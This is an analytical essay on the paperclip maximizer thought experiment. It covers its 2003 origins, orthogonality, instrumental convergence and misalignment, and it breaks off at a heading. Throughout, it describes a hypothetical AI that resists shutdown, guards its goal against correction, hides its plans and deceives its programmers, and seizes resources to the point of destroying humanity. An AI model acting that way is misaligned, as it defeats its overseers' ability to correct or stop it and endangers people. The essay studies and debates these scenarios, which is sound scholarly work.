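# The paperclip maximizer: what the thought experiment means, how it is misread, and what it does to public argument about AI risk

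## The story and the ideas it relies on

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which destroys humanity as a side effect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. It has since become the best-known shorthand for the risk that a very capable machine could do enormous harm without any ill will. Bostrom did not offer it as a forecast, and people disagree about what the paperclips stand for.

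In the story, a machine plans far better than any human, and its only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. At first it behaves well, because people who trust it leave it alone and give it more resources. It improves its own software, since a better planner makes more paperclips. It also works out that there would be fewer paperclips if people switched it off or changed its goal, so it hides its plans until nobody can stop it. Then it turns the planet's iron into paperclips, and after that it turns everything else within reach into more paperclips or into factories, power plants and spacecraft for making them. People die because the machine has other uses for the land, energy and food they need, and for the atoms in their bodies.

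This version doesn't say how the machine came to want paperclips, and readings of the story differ on that point. Yudkowsky's short reference entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the machine only by how it chooses among actions and doesn't mention where its goal came from. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes it as a system "instructed to construct paperclips", which implies that someone gave it an order. That order makes the story look like a warning about orders, whereas without it the story could be about how machines acquire goals, or only about what a powerful mind might conceivably want.

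### The terms

A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. The machine in the story has to be good at engineering, strategy and predicting human behavior, because otherwise people would stop it.

A maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected amount of one quantity. To calculate that amount, the agent multiplies the quantity in each possible outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. If N is the number of paperclips, a paperclip maximizer picks the action *a* for which E[N | *a*], the expected number of paperclips given that action, is largest. Yudkowsky's version also counts how long each paperclip lasts, so a clip that survives for two years is worth twice as much as one that survives for a year. He adds that the agent can have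 limited computing power and overlook better actions, as long as it always prefers the action with the most expected paperclips among those it has examined. Saying that such a machine "wants" paperclips describes only how it chooses and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with a final goal. Paperclips are the machine's final goal, while iron, electricity and staying switched on are instrumental. The machine therefore needs no separate survival drive, provided it can see that staying switched on leads to more paperclips. This answers the common objection that nobody would give a machine a survival instinct. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the point with an analogy. Almost everyone on an aeroplane bought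 a ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that passengers have a ticket-buying drive, since they bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere.

The argument relies on these definitions and two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the thesis and plotted intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine that only counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay; others calculate digits of pi or make paperclips. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, without any richer notion of wisdom or reasonableness. He allows some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold very complicated goals,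 and a brilliant mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay brilliant for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible for an intelligent machine, not which goals a real one is likely to have. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing. The paperclip story relies on it only to block the inference that an extremely clever machine must care about something better than paperclips.

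### Why such different goals lead to the same behaviour

The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the early case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would develop certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They would improve themselves, protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. His running example was a robot that only plays chess. In the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he warned that without very careful design such a robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources in order to play more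 or better chess.

Bostrom adopted the idea, crediting Omohundro, but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that people have no drive to file tax returns, yet most file because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want. His five convergent goals are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. The second is perhaps the least obvious. If a paperclip maximizer let someone change its goal to making stamps, it would make stamps in future, which is a bad result by its present standard. So it has a reason to prevent the change, even if its later self would be content.

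An older example has the same structure but a nobler goal. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite the case, which they found in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. Mathematicians would welcome a proof, but the machine seeking it would do much the same thing to the planet as the paperclip maximizer.

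Benson-Tilsen and Soares also tried to express the argument mathematically. In their model the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's total utility (the number it tries to maximize) is the sum of its utilities for the state of each region. The agent is indifferent to a region if its utility there is the same whatever happens. Suppose that humans live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and that the agent could extract resources there without any lasting setback to its plans elsewhere. Extraction cannot lower its total utility, and raises it whenever the extra resources allow a better plan in some other region. The agent therefore has no reason to leave the humans' region alone and often has a reason to take its resources. It will trade with others as long as trade brings in more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that anyone who already finds Omohundro's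 argument obvious will find the theorems trivial, but the model is useful because it shows where the harm comes from. The agent assigns people no value, rather than a negative one. A paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group to which both belonged, calls this "indifference, not malice".

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, so there are exceptions. A machine whose goal was to use as few resources as possible would not gather them. A convergent strategy also has to be better than the alternatives, not just useful. In Arbital's example, paying $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco beats staying at home, but it is a poor plan if someone else sells the ticket for $400. Anyone who claims that a maximizer would seize resources therefore has to argue that seizing them beats the alternatives, including honest trade, and that depends on the machine's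 situation as well as its goal.

### A shutdown calculation

An invented example makes the reasoning easier to inspect. The owners of a paperclip-making agent plan to shut it down next year. If it accepts, it expects to have made 10 million paperclips in total. If it resists, it has a 50% chance of escaping shutdown and making 10 billion, and a 50% chance of ending up with none. The expected totals are:

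- accept: 10,000,000
- resist: 0.5 × 10,000,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 5,000,000,000

Resisting comes out 500 times better, so a maximizer resists. This is a simple example of instrumental convergence. The ranking would be the same if the goal were stamps, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on any fact about paperclips.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem in 2021 that bears on how far the swap generalises. Roughly, they took an agent's rewards and shuffled them among the possible states of the world. Shutdown leads to one state forever, while staying on leaves many states open, so at least as many of the shuffles favour staying on as favour shutdown. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the larger argument, replies that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. If it values the shutdown state at 3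 and nothing else above 2, it will shut down, however many other agents would not. The theorem counts possible goals but does not give the probability that a real machine will have one of them.

Changing the agent's goals can also reverse the ranking, even if its intelligence and the odds it faces stay the same. Suppose the agent's goals include a penalty for disobeying its owners, worth 6 billion paperclips, which applies whether or not the resistance succeeds. Resisting now scores 5 billion minus 6 billion, or minus 1 billion. Accepting still scores 10 million, so the agent accepts. Any penalty above 4.99 billion would reverse the ranking.

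The first result depended on four assumptions. One was that the agent cares about a single quantity with no upper limit. If paperclips beyond the first 10 million were worth nothing to it, accepting shutdown would still give 10 million, but resisting would give only a 50% chance of 10 million, or 5 million expected, so the agent would let its owners switch it off. An unlimited goal also makes a fixed penalty unreliable, because the 6 billion penalty has little effect if the prize for successful resistance rises from 10 billion to 10 trillion. Limiting the goal doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to keep checking that there really are 32, and it would go on acquiring resources for this as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

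The agent also had to count paperclips made after the shutdown date, or it could gain nothing by resisting. Bostrom includes this condition in his account of self-preservation, which applies to agents whose goals extend some way into the future.

The machine's choice also depends on its chance of success. With these numbers, resisting produces more paperclips on average whenever that chance is above one in a thousand (10 million divided by 10 billion). The threshold is this low only because success would bring so many more paperclips. A system that could not make 10 billion paperclips even if left running has much less to gain. Bostrom accepts that agents without easy ways of getting and using resources may not find it worthwhile to gather more, and that the same may hold for agents with rivals of similar power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches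 a compatible conclusion more formally. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may predict little about agents in general. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which the machine in the story has.

The last assumption was that the agent had no competing goal. It is probably the most important of the four, since the penalty overturned the result even though the other three still held. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. It does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. So he separates three claims that writers on AI risk tend to conflate: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that they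 would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the third leads to the ending of the paperclip story, and it needs a much stronger argument than the first. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies two assumptions that could supply what is missing from the argument for catastrophe: that the agents place no final value on things like human welfare, or that their other goals can often outweigh a catastrophe for humanity.

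Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, attributes the chess robot's willingness to kill to its simple goal, which includes nothing that counts against murder, and he recommends adding goals that do. The paperclip story rules out competing goals by definition, because its machine's only goal is to make paperclips. The reasoning from there is hard to fault, and most of the serious disagreement is about whether a real machine would ever have only one goal.

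### Two ways to get the wrong goal

So it matters how a machine could end up with a goal its makers did not want. Researchers distinguish two kinds of failure. Outer misalignment means that the goal or measure people specified is not what they wanted. For example, if a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, they will keep calls short and hang up on some customers whose problems look difficult. The mistake is in the pay scheme, which rewards staff for finishing calls whether or not they solve the problem.

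Inner misalignment means that the system ends up with a goal other than the one people specified or rewarded. For example, suppose an owner teaches a dog to sit on command and rewards it only when it sits after hearing the word. Her rule rewards the right behavior, but she always has a treat visible in her hand, so the dog may learn to sit when it sees the treat instead of when it hears the word. If it does, she finds out when she says "sit" with empty hands and the dog doesn't respond.

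*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the two terms in a stricter form. In the paper, the outer problem is the gap between what the programmers intend and the objective used in training. The inner problem is the gap between that training objective and the trained system's objective, and it arises only if the system itself searches through options for those that score well on some internal standard. In the paper's toy example, an agent in a maze earns 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical scores in training. The difference appears only when the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

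The nearest equivalents in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, are "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation". To illustrate goal misspecification, the report describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. For goal misgeneralisation, it describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

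The paperclip story leaves open where the machine's goal came from, and there are three main ways to read it. On the arbitrary-goal reading, the paperclips stand for any goal that leaves out what humans value, however it arose. On the bad-instruction reading, people asked for paperclips and the machine obeyed them too literally, which is a case of outer misalignment. On the learned-goal reading, the goal arose in training without anyone asking for it, which is a case of inner misalignment.

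## The 2003 texts and their point that a goal can be arbitrary

The earliest known mention of the paperclips is in a message that Eliezer Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that hostile AIs would disturb him less if he thought they would share the qualities under discussion, but he expected only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems stupid to people only because they judge it from within human morality.

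To call a goal stupid, a person needs some idea of what is worth having, and Yudkowsky claims in the message that people get this idea from their own morality. A machine without that morality could plan superbly and never find anything wrong with paperclips as a goal. He asserted this in passing and didn't argue for it. He also didn't mention a factory or an order, or explain how the machine got its goal.

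### Bostrom's two uses of the example

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used paperclips twice in six pages, and the two passages lend themselves to different readings.

The first is in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. Under the heading that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, he describes two machines. One has the overriding goal of serving humanity and never wishes to free itself. The other has a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resists any attempt to change it. A human servant might come to resent the work, and a human paperclip maker would get bored, but he sees no reason why either machine should. He claims only that such machines are possible. This is an early version of the orthogonality thesis, which he named nine years later.

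The second passage describes how people might fail to give a superintelligence the overriding goal of benefiting everyone. Its creators might deliberately build it to serve only themselves, or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". Such a mistake could produce the paperclip machine, which turns the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. A subtler mistake could lead to a false utopia, a world that looks desirable now but has lost something essential to human flourishing. Bostrom then warns people to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, because they might get it.

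This second passage is the best support for the bad-instruction reading, since it has human error, good intentions and a warning about wishes. But Bostrom doesn't say that anyone asked for paperclips. His programmers were trying to build a machine that would benefit everyone, and they got paperclips instead. He assumed that designers would specify a machine's motivations, so the programmers' mistake is probably a case of outer misalignment. That is still different from a factory owner ordering paperclips and getting too many. The warning about wishes also comes directly after the false utopia and fits it better, since people might actually wish for a false utopia.

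An earlier part of the paper is stronger evidence against the bad-instruction reading. Bostrom writes that people would not always have to define a goal for a superintelligence in detail. They could ask it to help them work out the "real intention" of their request, which would reduce the risk from clumsy wording or confusion about what they want. It would be odd for him to then tell a story, a page or two later, about a superintelligence too literal-minded to understand what its owners meant.

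He immediately adds that people who hand such questions to the machine must still choose its top goal with great care, because it is only useful if its goals lead it to help. A paperclip maximizer could work out exactly what its programmers had intended, but it would use that knowledge to make more paperclips, perhaps by telling the programmers what they wanted to hear.

Bostrom later included his reason for thinking the machine would defend its goal in his account of instrumental convergence, but in 2003 he used it mainly to reassure. A true friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you, so a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be relied on not to deliberately rid itself of its friendliness. The argument applies equally to a superintelligence that starts out wanting to make paperclips, which is why the first choice of goal matters so much to him. He limits the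 argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal and says it need not apply to people, whose competing drives and ideals may not include one. He recommends building a superintelligence with an explicit top goal because a friendly one would be more dependable, though the same design would make a mistake harder to correct.

Although the paperclip example is a warning, Bostrom ends the paper by concluding that the best way to minimize overall risk is to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology.

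### Who thought of it first

Yudkowsky's message came four and a half months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, which ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003. Archived copies of Bostrom's homepage suggest that he put the paper online within days of the conference's end, since it is missing from the 29 July copy and present in the 5 August one. But academics usually submit conference papers months in advance, so he could have written his before March. The printed wording may also differ, because Bostrom describes his online copy as a "slightly revised" version of the one in the proceedings. He cites Yudkowsky in the paper for two other pieces of work but credits nobody for the paperclips.

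Yudkowsky has claimed the idea. In a 2018 interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, published by MIRI that year as *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*, he said of its origin, "As far as I know, it's me", and mentioned a search of mailing-list archives. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message he remembered writing, in which people lost control of an AI's utility function (the formula it uses to score outcomes) and the most efficient way to satisfy it turned out to be making tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Nobody appears to have found it. It would be more informative than the March message because it would describe how the machine came to have its goal.

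The nearest surviving text is a message Yudkowsky wrote on 29 May 2003, which does not mention paperclips. Hibbard (2003), a participant in Yudkowsky's mailing list, SL4, quotes it in a reply. Yudkowsky was objecting to a proposal to train an AI to value human happiness as it appears in faces, voices and body language. He wrote that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would also satisfy that goal, and that the AI would seem to work well until it was able to replace people with mannequins. The message describes the mechanism he later remembered, in which the most efficient way to satisfy a goal is to make an enormous number of tiny objects. But a person had proposed this goal, which makes it an example of outer misalignment. He may have written another message that is now lost, or his memory may have combined two that survive.

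Paperclips were not yet his default example of an AI disaster. In October 2003 he posted *Friendly AI Critical Failure Table*, a comic table for role-playing games in which players roll dice to learn how their attempt at a benevolent AI went wrong. In the first entry, the AI takes every spoken request literally as a wish and grants it. In another it falls madly in love with everyone, and in a third it makes people apply for wishes by post with a $25 fee. No entry mentions paperclips, but this is weak evidence, because most entries describe projects that nearly succeeded, and a paperclip maximizer would be a total failure. The table does suggest that he thought of over-literal wish-granting as a separate kind of mistake.

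The conference dates, the homepage dates and the details of the bounty are uncertain because they come from a chronology that an AI model compiled for an online discussion, and it contains at least one error. It puts the first discussion of paperclips on SL4 in June 2004, but Yudkowsky's message of 15 February 2004 discusses them at some length and quotes an earlier remark about them.

Online reference works have changed whom they credit with the paperclip maximizer. An older entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site greatly influenced by Yudkowsky's ideas, says Bostrom described it first. The entry's edit history shows that an editor replaced this with conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003. The current version, the AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* (2023), credits Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians list.

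On the surviving evidence, Yudkowsky has the earliest dated mention of the scenario and Bostrom the earliest dated description. Nobody has shown which of them had the idea first, or whether they had it independently, and knowing this would not settle what the story means. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a goal that nobody gave the machine, but neither 2003 text describes one. In Bostrom's, the programmers make a design mistake that gives the machine its paperclip goal.

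### The case for the arbitrary-goal reading

The February 2004 message also contains an early attempt to find a flaw in the example. Keith Henson, another SL4 member, suggested a machine that thought about what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic. It might then move on to report covers, which hold paper together better, and finally abandon paper and make magnetic storage instead. Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?"

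Henson's machine treats paperclips as people do, as a means of keeping papers together. If paperclips are the machine's final goal, it has no reason to consider what they are for. Learning about offices and stationery will change its methods but not its aim. Yudkowsky assumed a design in which the part that predicts the world is separate from the part that scores outcomes. He guessed that Henson had in mind something like reinforcement learning in neural networks, where the two can be mixed. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so nobody can assume that the two parts are separate in them.

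Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* sets out the fullest case that such a machine is possible. Suppose that aliens credibly offered to pay humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty in working out how to make a great many. They would need to answer two factual questions:

- How many paperclips would result from a given plan?
- How can we find a plan for which that number is high?

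They would also remember to eat, do scientific research and keep the peace, since all of that would help. Neither question depends on being paid, so an agent could ask the same questions and act on the answers simply because it wants paperclips.

The weak form of the thesis is that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature, because thinking is no harder for an agent that wants paperclips than for one that is paid to make them. The strong form would be false if the agent that wants paperclips had to be less capable, for instance because it had to avoid noticing that its goal was pointless.

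Arbital lists exceptions to both forms. Some goals are impossible to pursue well however much anyone pays, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. Also, not every design suits every goal. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, can only have goals about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to give it goals about objects in the outside world. Yudkowsky had named it in the March 2003 discussion as an example of an extremely effective and unalterably hostile system. By Arbital's account, it could not easily have been a paperclip maximizer, but the thesis only requires that at least one design could be.

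The weakest of the entry's other arguments appeals to the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim that no mind has some property has that many chances to be false. Arbital admits that this would apply to any property. The argument is useful against someone who imagines AI as a strange kind of person, but it gives no special reason to think that goals vary freely.

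A better argument applies the point about goal preservation to reflection. Just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, a paperclip maximizer would refuse a change that made it care about human welfare. Thinking longer about its goal might therefore not improve the goal, because the machine would judge any replacement by the goal it already has.

The deepest argument comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who noticed that writers on morality slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Arbital's argument relies on only a modest version of his point, that people can answer many questions of fact without deciding what is good. One such question is whether a plan or a new piece of software would lead to more paperclips. A machine could choose all its actions by answering questions like these. When it takes someone apart for their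 atoms, it has calculated only that this will lead to more paperclips, not that human life is worthless. Its success would not show whether paperclips are as good as people, so someone can accept the orthogonality thesis without believing that all values are equally justified.

The thesis also gives reason for hope, which is easy to miss in the paperclip example. If intelligence doesn't determine a machine's goal, then it doesn't prevent people from building a kind machine. Bostrom paired his paperclip machine with a loyal servant of humanity for much the same reason.

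### Why the object is dull

The dullness of paperclips is deliberate. The AI Alignment Forum's entry explains that nobody is likely to build a machine with this goal, and that paperclips carry little sense of danger or emotional weight, unlike winning wars or curing cancer. A machine built to win wars would make readers think about aggression. The entry points out that vaporizing everyone would eliminate cancer, but readers of that example might think the trouble lay in taking a noble cause too far. With paperclips, readers have neither aggression nor a noble cause to blame. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related point in 2012, when he questioned whether it makes sense to call such a machine a psychopath. A psychopath departs from human norms, which never applied to the paperclip maximizer.

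A comment on Yudkowsky's reference entry adds that people who predict a paperclip maximizer do not necessarily expect its goal to be so easy to understand. They mean any goal far enough from human preferences to produce a world equally worthless by human standards. The entry itself defines a paperclip as an arrangement of matter that people would see as worthless even from a very cosmopolitan point of view, one open to valuing ways of life quite unlike our own.

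That definition adds the claim that the goal is worthless, which an arbitrary goal need not be. A machine that filled the galaxy with strange music would have an arbitrary goal, but some people might see value in the result. The storyteller rules this out by picking an object that nobody could admire. Venkat Arun, writing on a University of Texas website, questions whether even paperclips would lead to a worthless result. He accepts that a machine indifferent to human life would be catastrophic for humanity, but suggests that relentless production might generate exploration, cooperation, conflict, evolution and perhaps culture. A defender could answer that a maximizer would get rid of anything that reduced its output of paperclips, culture included, though it is hard to know whether it could do that across a galaxy. Arun's doubt applies only to the assumption that everything that follows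 from the goal would be worthless, and doesn't affect the claim that such a goal is possible.

### The objection that a clever mind would discover morality

Many people suspect that a mind clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to see that paperclips are not worth it. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. Some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone happens to want.
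2. A superintelligence would discover this, just as it would discover calculus.
3. Having discovered it, the machine would pursue those things instead of paperclips.

Philosophers have long disputed the first step, but a defender of orthogonality can grant it. Bostrom came close to granting the second in 2003, when he wrote that if reasoning can find correct answers to ethical questions, a superintelligence would answer them more accurately than people do. The same paper also describes the paperclip machine. The two ideas are compatible because he treated what a machine knows about ethics as separate from the goals it is built to pursue.

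So the disagreement is mostly about the third step. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of the philosopher's survey paper, connects it with an old quarrel between Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought reason finds the means to whatever a person already wants, while Kant thought reason also constrains what a person should want. If Kant is right, more rational machines should have better values.

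Critics who take Kant's side often borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday. This seems irrational, and the critics conclude that a sufficiently intelligent being would outgrow it, as it would outgrow wanting paperclips.

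But Parfit stipulates that the man has no false beliefs. He knows that the operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is just a name in a calendar. If his preference is still irrational, then a person can be irrational in what he wants while being right about everything else, and getting better at predicting and planning would not obviously help. The example may well refute the idea that any consistent set of desires is as reasonable as any other, but the orthogonality thesis does not depend on that idea.

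A critic can define a truly rational being as one that responds correctly to every reason it has, including moral reasons. A paperclip maximizer is not truly rational by that definition. But it is hard to show that the abilities needed to outwit humanity come with this kind of rationality. A thinker can find contradictions among its values by reasoning and then fix them, though a machine that values only paperclips may have no such contradictions.

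Arbital lists four responses to the paperclip maximizer for someone who believes that knowing what is right must motivate any mind. They could deny that the machine is intelligent, even while it builds enormous solar collectors around stars, or deny that it really understands right and wrong, even if it perfectly predicts what people will say about them. They could claim that it must have some defect that makes it worse at getting things done, or they could give up the belief. Only the claim about a defect would, if true, make anyone safer, because the first two responses change only what we call the machine.

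The same reply partly answers the complaint that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The complaint has some basis, because Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom", whereas his later account of orthogonality is about skill at prediction and planning. If wisdom includes caring about the right things, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is a contradiction. Dropping wisdom from the definition removes the contradiction, and the machine is just as dangerous. This doesn't settle the factual question of whether a system can reason well enough about everything else to defeat humanity and still not reason its way out of its goal.

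Aaronson, who had explained the example sympathetically in 2012, later identified why many people find this hard to believe. The machine would have to master human moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never use it to question its own goal. He accepted that this is possible but denied that it is trivial. Con artists give defenders some support, since they may know exactly what their victims consider right and use that knowledge to rob them. But con artists are human, and most of them care about someone, so their example shows only that moral knowledge doesn't always govern behavior, not that a mind could have all of that knowledge and be unmoved by it.

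Another objection is that intelligence and goals cannot be separated. On this view, a superintelligence with a compulsion to make paperclips might set it aside while developing mining, manufacturing and space travel, and then never return to it. A patient paperclip maximizer would indeed develop these technologies first, but to abandon paperclips it would have to start valuing technology for its own sake. People do change in this way, as when someone saves for retirement and ends up unable to spend the money. Bostrom's argument about goal preservation is a reason to doubt that a machine with one explicit top goal would change like this, but he said the argument need not apply to minds as untidy as ours. An untidy machine might lose interest in paperclips, but it would not necessarily become moral.

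The objection from morality does not show that a paperclip maximizer is impossible. Anyone who thinks Kant may have been right has some reason to doubt the thesis, especially its strong form. But relying on the objection for safety would be a mistake, because safety would then depend on a disputed theory of ethics, a disputed theory of motivation and the machine reaching the right conclusion before it does any damage.

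### From possible goals to likely ones

Even if the arbitrary-goal reading survives these objections, it supports only a limited conclusion. The paperclip example refutes the claim that a superintelligence would have to be good, but it does not show how often one would turn out bad. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", and Yudkowsky accepted that what matters is how probable a disaster is, not just whether it is possible.

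The makers of an AI try to influence its goal, successfully or not, so the odds of its having a particular goal depend on their methods. Researchers do sometimes speak of random utility functions, as if the goal were drawn at random. One method that Yudkowsky's entry mentions gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions, so that a goal whose description is ten bits longer gets roughly a thousandth of the weight. Human values would presumably take a very long description, so almost every goal drawn this way would leave them out. That doesn't show how likely a real AI is to leave them out, because nobody builds an AI by drawing its goal at random.

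A goal also doesn't have to match human values to leave room for people. Someone who woke up in an alien civilization would probably not kill everyone there, even if they could get away with it and wanted very different things from life. Many personal goals are compatible with giving some weight to what others want. Yudkowsky answers that this kind of niceness comes from human evolution, or at least from evolution, and that AIs will not have it by default. He may be right, but that is a claim about how AIs will acquire their goals, and it doesn't follow from orthogonality.

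Random goals cause trouble for instrumental convergence too, as an invented example shows. An agent can bring about any one of ten final states of the world. One is its own shutdown. The other nine require it to stay on, and two of those nine also require it to get rid of humanity. Give each state a random value, independently of the others, so that each has a one-in-ten chance of being the agent's favorite:

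- chance that the agent prefers to stay on: 9/10
- chance that it prefers to get rid of humanity: 2/10

Most of these agents would avoid shutdown, but only a fifth would want to get rid of people. The one-fifth figure depends entirely on how many of the ten states involve a catastrophe, and nobody knows how to count such states in the real world.

A defender of convergence would reply that real goals do not score each state separately. An agent that wants as much as possible of anything made of matter, whether paperclips or stamps, will favor states in which it controls more matter. This is a good reply for goals of that kind, but it is much weaker for goals that an agent can achieve with modest resources or that give some weight to other people's wishes. Under the arbitrary-goal reading, a superintelligence could have any of these goals, and the reading gives no reason to expect one kind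 more than another.

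## How the example became public shorthand and what retellings changed

Most people probably first meet the paperclip maximizer in a blog post, a game or a newspaper column, not in the 2003 texts. Yudkowsky did not explain in his message how the machine got its goal, and Bostrom attributed the goal to a mistake by programmers who were trying to build something else. Later versions often add a person or a company that wanted paperclips, which changes what readers are likely to think went wrong.

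### From mailing lists to a bestseller

For about ten years the example circulated mostly among people who already took the risk seriously. The AI Alignment Forum's entry lists 42 posts on the subject, the two earliest being essays that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. In one of them, *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, a paperclip maximizer is humanity's opponent in a puzzle about when to cooperate. By the early 2010s LessWrong's users treated it as a stock character that regular readers would recognize without explanation, in posts such as *Ethical dilemmas for paperclip maximizers* (2011) and *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* (2013). Outsiders picked it up occasionally. According to the title of a July 2011 post, the novelist who wrote *Robopocalypse*, about a robot uprising, had cited "Yudkowsky's paperclip scenario".

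Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the example a much larger audience. It came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September, and became a bestseller. According to *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, Elon Musk promoted the book on Twitter and Bill Gates recommended it. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, wrote that Bostrom meant the example to expose flaws in how people picture superintelligence, since they tend to imagine a particularly clever math nerd. Her article opens with a machine that "just wants more paper clips" ending humanity. In one version in the book, the machine starts out running a factory, whereas in the 2003 paper the factories appear only at the end. An article on the Oxford Martin School website repeats the factory setting.

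The blogger Tim Urban retold the story with handwritten notes in place of paperclips in *The AI Revolution* (2015), a two-part post on his site Wait But Why, whose fans, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. In his version, a 15-person startup called Robotica builds Turry, an AI with a mechanical arm that writes notes by hand. The team has it repeatedly practice one note, "We love our customers. ~Robotica", because companies will pay for marketing mail that people open. Turry eventually kills everyone and goes on writing notes. Urban's readers learn who built the machine, what they asked it to do and how they hoped to make money from it. A reader called deanmarano also posted the episode separately as *The story of Turry*.

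Also in 2015, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, told a version with stamps on the YouTube channel Computerphile. A stamp collector builds a machine that can predict the results of any series of messages it might send over the internet. The machine compares all the possible series and sends the one that would leave the collector with the most stamps after a year. Some series would lead to a few purchases from other collectors. Others would take over the world's printers, and the highest-scoring ones would use people as raw material, since paper and human bodies contain many of the same elements. The video is useful because it shows that a maximizer can do harm just by finding options that score higher, without turning malicious. But the goal again comes from an owner, who wanted stamps.

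In June 2016 The Economist described the machine itself as choosing the goal. Innovation Toronto's copy of the article, *Frankenstein's paperclips*, describes a hypothetical AI "which decides to amass as many paperclips as possible". The article attributes this to Bostrom, but in his 2003 paper the machine doesn't decide on its goal. The difference matters because "decides" suggests that the machine had a reason. If it did, paperclips are not its final goal, and a reader can fairly ask why such a clever machine didn't choose better. The rest of the summary is good. It mentions that the machine improves itself and resists attempts to divert it, and it draws the lesson that AIs need not have humanlike motives. The following year a kottke.org post, *Universal Paperclips*, introduced the thought experiment with The Economist's sentence, including the words "he says", so new readers saw the magazine's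 word "decides" attributed to Bostrom.

### Universal Paperclips

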